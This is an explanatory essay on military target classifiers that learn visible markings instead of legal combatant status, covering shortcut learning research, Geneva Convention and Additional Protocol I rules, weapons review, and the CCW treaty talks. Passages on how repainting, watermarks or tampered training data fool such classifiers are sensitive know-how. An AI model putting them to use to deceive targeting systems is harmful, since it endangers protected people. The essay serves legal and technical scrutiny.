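# When target classifiers learn visible markings instead of combatant status

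## Target classifiers, legal status and learned shortcuts

A target classifier is a trained computer model that sorts data from a camera, radar or other sensor into categories such as tank, truck, soldier or civilian. Armed forces use these models to search drone video and satellite images for possible targets. Under the law of war, the right to attack a person or object depends on what they are and what they are doing at the time, but a picture often shows neither.

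*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of two British FV434s, which are tracked armoured vehicles. Engineers use one and medics use the other, and little besides a few small emblems on the medical vehicle distinguishes them. An enemy may normally attack the engineers' vehicle but must normally spare the medical one. Armies also use the Boxer, the Fuchs and the M113 in both roles. Hinck and colleagues doubt that the software in present drones and missiles could tell the two FV434s apart.

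Status is how the law of war classifies a person or object at a given moment, and it determines whether an enemy may attack. A marking is any visible sign of identity, such as a uniform, an armband, a painted letter or a logo. The emblems on the medical FV434 are markings that also have a legal meaning. The protective emblem identifies medical and certain relief personnel, vehicles and buildings. The forms in use today are the red cross, the red crescent and the red crystal. States first recognised the red cross in the Geneva Convention of 1864. The law also recognises the red lion and sun, which has been out of use since 1980.

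A marking such as a uniform is often good evidence of a person's status, but the status can change quickly while the marking stays the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) points out that a person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds, by surrendering or by passing out from a wound. Most protected people carry no emblem, according to *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), so an attacker has to recognise them by other signs, such as an injury or the absence of a weapon.

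### From labelled images to a decision

To train a classifier, people collect pictures, draw a box around each object and assign it a category from a fixed list. Military pictures are scarce, so the collections tend to be small. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used 3,316 video frames from a collection that a European defence project recorded from drones and ground vehicles at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The frames contain 10,683 labelled objects, with 5,414 under "person" and 5,269 under "vehicle". MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 328,000 images.

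The developers then train a model on such images. The model is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which turns an image into a score for every category on the list. The training program measures the error between those scores and the image's label, adjusts each value slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers usually start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and continue its training on images closer to the task. Liezenga and colleagues tested how well eight off-the-shelf detectors (programs that locate objects as well as naming them) could perform without training on any military images. The best approached 30% on a standard measure of average precision, and the group concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

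In use, the model receives a new image and returns a category and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, for each object it finds. Someone has to set the threshold, the score above which the system alerts an operator or, in some weapons, acts. *Aircraft Detection in Satellite Imagery using Deep Learning Object Detectors* (Abbasi, Jamuna and colleagues, 2026) plots the effect of moving the threshold for a detector that sorts aircraft into Civilian, Military and Private. The detector's precision was 97%, so about 3 in every 100 of its detections were wrong, and its recall was 85%, so it missed about 15 in every 100 aircraft. These figures are rough because the dataset had only 408 images, 20 of them for testing. A higher threshold generally raises precision but lowers recall.

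A confidence score of 0.97 for "military" means, roughly, that the image resembles training images with that label. It does not estimate the chance that an attack would be lawful. A strict threshold would not protect the ambulance in the photograph either. If the model has learned the shape of the hull, it will give both FV434s much the same high score, and a threshold that accepts one will also accept the other.

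### Recommending a target and striking it

What happens after an alert depends on the system around the classifier. A decision-support system shows the output to a person. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes such systems as combining sources like satellite images, social media feeds and mobile phone signals to give commanders analyses, recommendations and predictions. The US military's Maven Smart System is one such system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares nearby strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then orders the strike. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells a fictional story about technology that it says advanced militaries already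 use. In the story, algorithms scan satellite images of a town for anomalies and flag twelve sites as potential targets, including a disused community centre with unmarked trucks coming and going.

The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon, from a US Department of Defense directive quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), is a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". No definition is universally accepted, but the ICRC (2026) uses nearly the same words. It adds that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, a generalised description such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. A weapon does not meet the ICRC definition just because it navigates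 autonomously or can stay locked on to a target that a person has already chosen. A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence, as landmines do.

Hinck and colleagues describe the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which uses a simple target profile. Over the battlefield, it searches a radius of about 150 metres with infrared and radar sensors. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and if two of the three fit the profile, it attacks without human confirmation. A red cross painted on a vehicle's roof would hardly change the vehicle's shape, material or temperature.

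This matters less for most autonomous weapons now in service, because forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, which are recognizable as military by their form, and mostly where no civilians are present. The ICRC sees the range of targets broadening. It gives the example of a weapon meant to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could also trigger it.

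The same classifier can be used with or without a human check, and whether that check catches its mistakes depends on what the human can see. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question, and of users who end up as a "human rubber stamp". An operator who sees only the same blurred image as the model, with the word "vehicle" and a number beside it, cannot find the emblem that the model missed.

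### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general account of how models come to rely on the wrong features, and grouped many known failures under one name. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the designer meant the model to use. Shortcut learning means learning a rule that relies on such a feature. For example, a network may recognise cows very well on grass but fail to recognise one on a beach. Most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, and since training rewards any feature that predicts the label, the network learned to rely on the grass.

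A target classifier may rely on a uniform, a painted letter or the terrain behind a vehicle, much as an image classifier may rely on grass to recognize a cow. The military error can be harder to correct, because a picture of a truck may not show whether it is carrying ammunition or refugees, whereas anyone who looks at a picture of a cow on a beach can see the cow.

Published label lists vary widely in how closely they match legal status. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) uses one collection with 18 classes of military vehicle, including the Boxer and the Fuchs. That collection has no class for ambulances, so a Boxer with a red cross on its side would be labelled a Boxer. When comparing off-the-shelf detectors, the paper put the "ambulance" category from a civilian collection into the general class "vehicle", which also included the battle tanks in the test footage.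 That is reasonable for testing whether software can find vehicles at all, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of them to attack.

Other lists use words that sound more like status. The aircraft detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained has the classes Civilian, Military and Private, but the people who assigned these labels presumably had little more than the picture to go on. The robotics paper *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) is unusually explicit about substituting appearance for status, stating, "A probable terrorist is a human with a gun in our model". Its classifier draws a red box around any armed person and prints the percentage probability that the person is a terrorist, so a farmer with a shotgun would also get a red box.

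The label is meant to record status, but the image shows only appearance, and the test score measures how often the model's answer matches the label. A model that relies only on the marking therefore scores exactly the share of test images in which marking and label agree. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 images of vehicles, all labelled with their true status, and that the marking agrees with that status in 990 of them. The model that relies on the marking will score 99%. A model that somehow identified status correctly every time would score 100%, and few developers would worry about the difference. If the annotators instead took their labels from the markings, the first model will score 100% and the second 99%, so anyone who chooses by score will choose the wrong model.

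Geirhos and colleagues reproduced this situation on a small scale. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but at least three rules would have worked on those pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. The network's rule became clear only when the experimenters moved the shapes around. Its performance then fell to random guessing because it had learned position.

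A high test score on military data can hide the same problem. On a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, where networks reach about 99% accuracy, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, still got 73.3% after blanking out the vehicles. People can also reach the right answer from an unreliable cue. In an example from *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), a combatant sees someone receiving help from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion is correct only by luck, because the charity also treats fighters, but a test score would count it like any other correct answer.

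A poor score is not much more informative about what the model relies on. Alblas and colleagues ran a single classifier on vehicles from three videos from Ukraine and got accuracies of 81%, 45% and 88%. They attributed the variation to video quality, which is plausible, but the percentages alone would fit a change of terrain or paint just as well. Finding the cause requires looking through the errors for a pattern, which is still largely manual and slow.

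## What the law requires, and what a uniform or marking proves

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 to supplement the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, is the main treaty on who and what an army may attack. It applies mainly to wars between states. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. The article does not mention uniforms or insignia.

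Under Article 43, members of a party's armed forces are combatants, except medical personnel and chaplains. The armed forces consist of all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who is neither in those forces nor in certain groups listed in Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention, the treaty on prisoners of war. These groups include regular soldiers, inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader, and militias and resistance movements that meet four conditions. Article 4 also gives prisoner-of-war status to war correspondents, supply contractors and others who accompany an army without belonging to it, but they remain civilians even if they ride in army trucks and dress much like soldiers.

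Whether a person may be attacked also depends on their conduct and condition. Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 41, combatants become hors de combat, and therefore protected, if they fall into enemy hands, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or otherwise helpless because of wounds or sickness. This protection lasts only while they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat.

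Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by nature. The ICRC also gives the examples of a hill, a hotel while it houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A camera can recognise a tank by its shape, but the hotel looks the same after the troops have left.

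### States outside the Protocol

The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Russia and Ukraine are parties.

States that haven't joined the treaty must still follow customary law, which binds all states because states generally observe its rules and regard them as obligatory. The ICRC considers most of the rules above customary, including distinction, the protection of people hors de combat, the loss of civilian protection during direct participation, the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify targets. Most customary rules on attacks also apply in civil wars, where there is no formal combatant status and the legal question is usually whether someone is a fighter in an armed group.

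States agree less about how to treat people whose status is in doubt. Under Article 50, such a person counts as a civilian. The ICRC describes the customary rule more loosely, as a duty to assess whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. The United States long denied that customary law presumes civilian status, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The United States also objects to part of Article 44(3), on fighters without uniforms, and states disagree about whether customary law obliges them to review new weapons.

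### Ten cases

The table applies these rules to people and objects that a target classifier might encounter. "Lawful target" means only that the rule of distinction permits the attack. The attacker must still refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

| Case | What a camera may show | Status | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier fighting | Uniform, rifle, other soldiers nearby | Lawful target | Membership of the armed forces, with no condition in Article 41 met |
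| The same soldier surrendering or wounded | The same uniform, perhaps a rifle within reach | Protected | A clear intention to surrender, or incapacity, without hostile acts or attempts to escape |
| Uniformed medic | The same uniform, perhaps an armband and a pistol | Protected | Exclusive assignment to medical work, with no harmful acts outside it |
| Fighter without uniform | Jeans, perhaps no visible weapon | Lawful target | Membership of the armed forces, or a fighting role in an armed group |
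| Civilian in surplus camouflage | Camouflage jacket, boots, perhaps a hunting rifle | Protected | No membership and no direct part in hostilities |
| Civilian taking a direct part | Ordinary clothes | Lawful target while the participation lasts | What the person is doing, for which side, and whether it has ended |
| Captured armoured vehicle | A familiar enemy design, with old or new paint | Lawful target for the captor's enemy | Which side now controls it |
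| Armoured ambulance | Armoured hull, perhaps a red cross | Protected | Exclusive medical use, with no harmful acts outside it |
| The ambulance's military twin | The same hull | Lawful target | Military use |
| Former barracks, now a school | Long buildings around a yard, perhaps a perimeter wall | Protected | Present use, with no military role |

A model that labeled everyone in military dress a combatant and everyone else a civilian would be right about only one of the six people in the table, the soldier who is fighting. Uniforms can still be useful evidence. At a front line, most people wearing them are probably soldiers who may lawfully be attacked, so the model could score well there. But it would misclassify the wounded, people surrendering, medics and civilians in military surplus clothing, all of whom the law protects.

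Direct participation is perhaps the hardest status to determine from an image. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to sell them for personal gain, the theft is an ordinary crime and the thief remains protected. If the aim is to help the other side, the theft counts as direct participation and the thief is a lawful target for as long as it lasts. The two thefts would look the same on camera. The ICRC's 2009 guidance asks whether the act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether the person intends it to support one side against the other. Governments have disputed parts of that guidance, but any reasonable version of the test will involve intent and causation.

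Surrender is meant to be visible, but states have not agreed on a sign for it. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC adds that a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands can look to a sensor much like a soldier preparing to shoulder one. It concludes that using autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may sometimes violate the ban on fighting so that there are no survivors. The risk is greatest when a force uses such weapons in swarms.

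Captured vehicles pose a different problem because capture changes which side may attack them. Once an army captures an enemy tank, the tank becomes that army's own equipment, and its former owner may attack it. A classifier that correctly identifies the design, such as a T-72, has not established which side the crew is on. If the new owners repaint the tank, the paint may help, but only if the model has learned to use it and the enemy has not copied it.

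### The legal effect of uniforms and emblems

The law attaches consequences to visible signs. Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention requires certain militias and resistance movements to have a responsible commander, wear a fixed distinctive sign recognisable at a distance, carry arms openly and obey the laws of war. Article 44(3) of Additional Protocol I requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for it. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they keep combatant status if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying before an attack.

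The rules on uniforms and markings mostly govern what happens after capture. A fighter who breaks them may lose the rights of a prisoner of war and face trial for acts that would be lawful for a uniformed soldier. Clothing does not change whether someone is a soldier or a civilian, so the enemy may still attack a soldier in jeans, but may not attack a farmer merely because he wears a camouflage jacket. A uniform is evidence that its wearer belongs to an armed force, and how strong that evidence is depends on who else in the area wears similar clothes.

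Similarly, the law protects medical personnel, vehicles and buildings because of the work they do, and the emblem only helps the enemy recognise them. The technical annex to the Protocol expressly states that its identification rules do not themselves create the right to protection. An ambulance without an emblem is therefore still legally protected. Commanders sometimes order medical units to cover their emblems to avoid revealing a position. The units keep their legal protection but are much harder to recognise.

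An attacker's liability depends partly on what the attacker could have known. A gunner who has checked everything feasible and reasonably mistakes an unmarked medical M113 for a troop carrier has probably not committed a war crime. A force would have a weaker legal defense if it knew its classifier could not tell the two apart and used it anyway in an area with ambulances.

A vehicle can also lose its protection while still displaying the emblem, if its users commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian duties, such as carrying ammunition to the front. Medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a visible rifle does not prove such an act. Even after a harmful act, the attacker must normally give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the unit ignores it. A classifier that always spared vehicles with a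 red cross would rarely spare one that had lost its protection, and those mistakes would err on the side of caution. But it would also give an enemy a reason to paint red crosses on trucks, which is itself a serious violation.

### What an attacker must do about doubt

The Protocol's presumption for people is in Article 50, and Article 52 contains a similar one for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, places of worship and schools. Neither article gives a percentage for how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it would apply the presumption for people only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information, and that the presumption did not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

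A fixed threshold on the classifier's confidence score, such as counting anything below 0.9 as civilian, is a poor test of doubt, because doubt depends on the surroundings as well as the picture. Suppose a model flags 95% of military trucks as military, but also flags 5% of civilian trucks. On a supply road with 980 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, it will flag about 931 military trucks and one civilian truck, so almost every alert will be correct. On a road out of a besieged town with 20 military trucks and 980 civilian ones, it will flag 19 military trucks and 49 civilian ones, so only 28% of the alerts will be correct, even though the model and its threshold are unchanged.

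Relying on markings makes the calculation less reliable, because error rates can change from place to place. If the model identifies military trucks by their green paint, its error rate may stay at 5% on roads where few civilians drive green trucks but rise sharply where farmers have bought old army vehicles. A commander who does not know that the model uses paint has no reason to expect this, and the screen does not show how much doubt there is about the trucks in the second area.

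The ICRC argues that the assessments required in cases of doubt are contextual and qualitative, and that developers cannot reduce them to numerical values in a target profile. This seems right about intent and direct participation, but less obviously so about whether a vehicle is a particular model of tank. Numbers can help with that question if the commander knows how the developers measured them, though the commander still has to know what else is on the road.

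### Verifying the target

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker who discovers that the target is civilian must cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC reads these duties as requiring timely information from all reasonably available sources, which the force should keep collecting until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

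A classifier's output can be one of those sources, but the duty would be hard to satisfy with that output alone if the operator could keep the drone circling for another minute, check a list of hospitals or call a unit on the ground. A second classifier adds little if it relies on the same marking. If both models respond to a painted letter, they will agree about any truck with that letter on its door, and their agreement may give an operator false confidence. Better confirmation comes from information that would be different if the truck were civilian, such as where it loaded its cargo or who its driver has been talking to by radio.

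It is harder to say when an attack begins with autonomous weapons, because the user does not choose the particular target. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of operation, will be lawful. If civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger a weapon meant for troop carriers, activating it there would be an indiscriminate attack. States disagree about when an attack begins, and a state that thinks it begins when the weapon selects a target might reach a different result. A person must still make the legal judgement, though, and there may be nobody able to make it after activation.

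The ICRC also expects users to understand the weapon's sensors and target profile, and how it reacts to tampering and deception. It compares this with laser-guided munitions, whose users need to know that smoke can interfere with the guidance. By the same reasoning, the user of a classifier would need to know which features it relies on, which a manufacturer's accuracy figure would not show.

The weapon's technical limits do not excuse the user from taking precautions that were otherwise available. If another weapon would let a person look again before the strike, the ICRC considers that the law may require the force to use it. This could matter a lot in practice, because forces buy autonomous weapons partly for their speed and their ability to work where the enemy jams communications.

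### Reviewing a weapon before use

Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review would be the easiest time for lawyers to ask what a classifier has learned. However, the article does not specify a procedure or require states to publish the results.

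The ICRC holds that reviewers need to be able to understand and predict how an autonomous weapon will behave in its normal or expected circumstances of use. In war, those circumstances include an enemy who repaints vehicles, changes uniforms and captures equipment. A reviewer who receives only the score on a test set with the same markings as the training set learns very little about how the weapon will behave in those circumstances. The reviewer could reasonably ask who assigned the labels, what evidence they had besides the image, and how the output changes when someone changes the marking.

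A state must also conduct a new review if a modification alters the weapon's function or effects. Classifiers make this duty burdensome. If an army retrains its model every month because the enemy keeps changing its paint, each new version may use a different mix of features, even if its overall accuracy hardly changes. A full legal review every month is probably unrealistic, so the army would need a standard set of tests for each version and a rule for when the results require lawyers to look again.

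It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets to a person. The ICRC leaves such decision-support systems out of its analysis of autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Automation bias is a good practical reason to review software that only recommends targets anyway, particularly when the operator has only a few seconds to decide.

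### The United States directive

The United States has no obligation under Article 36, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. It also has a policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). This version took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing one from 2012, and was still listed as the most recent update in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

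The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not fix a level, which gives the department considerable freedom. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon is exempt, as Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapon System directive* explains. The directive does not ban weapons that operate without a human in the loop, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy at the time, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

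For target classifiers, the directive's testing provisions may matter more than its phrase about human judgement. The 2023 text calls for tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Changing a painted letter is an easy countermeasure, so a serious application of the directive ought to include it. However, the directive does not specify a test for this. It is also a department policy, which the government can change or waive without asking other states.

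CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to use it to tighten the definitions. A newer text may therefore have replaced the 2023 provisions.

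### The treaty talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on the subject for years. According to its *Rolling text* (2025), by December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Nothing was final, because the group decides by consensus.

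The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing all others to target only objects that are military by nature. To illustrate the limit on objects, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. An earlier draft of the group's text contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

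These proposals would remove many of the cases in the table from autonomous weapons. Such weapons could not be used to classify a person as a combatant from a uniform or to target requisitioned trucks. They could still strike an armoured ambulance, even if they followed the proposed rule, because the ICRC includes armoured personnel carriers among typical military objectives by nature, and some of the same vehicles serve as army ambulances. To prevent this, the user would have to make sure that no ambulances were in the area. The proposals would also not cover decision-support software, since a person makes the final choice.

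Other governments have argued that existing law is enough. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists "no further legal measures are needed" as an option in earlier rounds of talks, and Russia has taken this position repeatedly. Critics sometimes underrate this argument. The rules on distinction, verification and weapons review apply to any technology, so an unlawful attack remains unlawful even if it was based on a classifier's output. A treaty written now might also forbid systems that later prove better than frightened soldiers at identifying targets. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for example by making weapons more accurate.

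The ICRC agrees that a rigorous review under existing law should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But it objects that states disagree about what the general rules require of autonomous weapons, and argues that specific rules would settle the matter in advance. For target classifiers, this objection is partly right. Two states could apply the same duty of verification, with one demanding evidence that a model does not rely on markings and the other accepting 95% accuracy on a test set. Existing law would give neither state a clear answer. But a new treaty would help only if its drafters could describe a better standard, and the current drafts cover predictability, reliability and realistic testing only in general terms.

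The talks culminated in the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Midway through it, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. One proposal called for states to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this proposal was weakened during the closed final sessions. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries, but the changes in wording are informative in themselves. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

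The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but states have yet to settle its legal force. Because the decision requires consensus, any single state can block a binding text. Supporters of a treaty may now pursue one outside the CCW, as happened with anti-personnel mines. The CCW adopted restrictions on mines in 1996, but most states found them too weak, and a separate treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

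## How training makes a classifier depend on markings

During training, a network receives images, labels and a penalty for each wrong or low-confidence answer, but no information about the law of war. Using a marking that usually accompanies a label lowers the average penalty very efficiently, even if the marking has nothing to do with why the label is correct.

The usual penalty, called the logistic or cross-entropy loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that has learned nothing gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5, so its loss is about 0.69 per image. The loss falls to 0.02 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, and rises to 3.9 when that probability is 0.02.

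### A sign on 95% of enemy vehicles

Suppose a training set holds 500 enemy vehicles, of which 475 (95%) carry a painted sign, and 500 other vehicles, of which 10 (2%) carry it. Classifying vehicles by the sign alone gets 475 enemy vehicles and 490 others right, an accuracy of 96.5%. If the model sets its probabilities to match these frequencies, the average penalty falls by nearly four-fifths, from 0.69 to about 0.15, even though the model has learned nothing else about the vehicles.

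Large penalties now remain on only 35 images, the 25 enemy vehicles without the sign and the 10 others with it. Each image produces a correction proportional to 1 − p, so an image the model already gets right with 98% confidence produces a twenty-fifth of its original correction. The network could learn a general feature that handles the 35 exceptions, such as the shape of the hull. A large network can also memorise them, which would give it a perfect training score while it still relied on the sign for every new image.

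Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured these corrections in a model that detects toxic online comments. The corrections from comments that fitted the shortcut soon shrank almost to nothing. Those from the rarer comments that did not fit it started large but eventually faded too.

Now suppose that the enemy stops painting the sign on most of its vehicles and more of the other vehicles start to carry it. In a new sample of 500 enemy vehicles and 500 others, 20% of the enemy vehicles and 10% of the others have the sign. The same rule flags 100 enemy vehicles and 50 others. Its accuracy is 55%, and a third of its alerts are wrong, compared with about one in fifty before. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a model that uses only the sign gives every unmarked vehicle the same score. A threshold low enough to catch the 400 missed enemy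 vehicles would also flag the 450 unmarked others.

Using the marking was reasonable while it was good evidence of combatant status, and a statistically ideal classifier would have used it too. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore define shortcut bias as reliance on a feature beyond that of an ideal classifier. They found that networks rely too much on some features, and that how much they rely on a feature depends on how easily they can extract it as well as how well it predicts the label.

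### Why a clear marking comes first

In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. When the two colours were equally reliable, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably. In related tests on artificial data, deeper networks showed more of this bias, while linear models showed little.

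Contrast has a similar effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits in which one pixel also gave a clue to the label. When the pixel was faint, standard training favoured the digit and did better than Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns features more evenly. Standard training favoured a bright pixel over the digit, and then did worse than Muon. A white letter on a dark green hull resembles the bright pixel. But the terrain behind the vehicle covers far more of the image than the letter, so it may be even easier for a network to use.

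A feature that a network learns early can hold back one it would learn later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct label depends on whether two input values match, so neither value predicts the label alone. A third value, the shortcut, almost always agrees with the label. The network learns the shortcut first, and its reliance on it grows exponentially. Once the network classifies the ordinary examples confidently, learning slows and the two-value rule stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and zero on examples where it fails. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the two-value rule if the shortcut were absent.

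The proof requires a nearly perfect correlation between the shortcut and the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when a fixed share of examples breaks this pattern, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut alongside it. Real target classifiers are much larger than the network in the proof, so the proof is better evidence about the mechanism than about any particular system. The comparison with legal status still seems apt, because status usually depends on a combination of facts. A rifle is weak evidence of status unless one also knows whether its owner is a soldier, a medic or a hunter, whereas a uniform predicts the label "combatant" by itself.

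### Where the correlation enters the data

Annotators can create the correlation. Someone who labels drone footage may have no evidence except the painted sign, and will then label every truck that carries it as an enemy truck. This mislabels the 35 exceptions, so the sign matches the label in every image. Taking labels from other evidence, such as unit records or reports from the ground, would fix this, but nobody has such evidence for most wartime footage. An adversary who can tamper with the training data could also plant such a correlation.

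Even with correct labels, a classifier can learn the wrong features if its pictures come from too few places. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to find breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals. One hospital's images were pinkish and the other's were more purple. The researchers arranged the data so that the tint matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. The network scored 99% on held-out images with the same arrangement, but 55% on a balanced test. Snow could mislead a military classifier in the same way if the pictures of enemy vehicles came from one winter front and the others came from a summer exercise. Backgrounds in radar images can contain similar clues.

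In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, carry a watermark in Chinese characters, usually the name of a carton factory or its contact person. When they added a transparent watermark to every test picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it labeled many unrelated objects as cartons. The watermark's wording did not have to match the wording in the training pictures, which suggests that the network had learned to respond to the presence of a mark. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more still partly depended on watermarks. By analogy, a classifier that has learned one army's painted letter might also respond to an aid agency's logo, though this would need testing.

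Some protected groups, such as medics, aid convoys and surrendering soldiers, hardly appear in the training data because they are a small part of most combat footage. If nearly everyone in uniform in the training images is an active combatant, a network can score very well without learning to recognise a stretcher or raised hands.

In August 2025, Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined problems of this kind in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. They define bias as a systemic, unfair and unintended inclination towards or against certain people. It can enter through existing social inequalities, through developers' choices about data and labels, or during use. The study draws on published literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases,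 so it explains how errors could arise but does not measure how often they do.

One of the two paths to harm that Bruun and Bo describe is misidentification, in which the system takes a protected person or object for a target. The 50 false alerts in the example above would be errors of this kind. The risk is especially high where fighters wear no uniform, because developers then have to choose other signs of hostility. A system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them, or treat a group of armed men as fighters when they are hunting or celebrating. These signs can be worse evidence of status than uniforms, so a model does not learn to track status just because there are no uniforms to rely on.

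The other path is failure to identify, in which the system does not detect protected people or objects at all. A model that has seen few wheelchair users may overlook them, and a system that estimates civilian presence from phone activity may miss people without phones. A commander who relies on such a system may underestimate the civilian harm from an attack. SIPRI adds that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so prewar data may represent the wartime population poorly.

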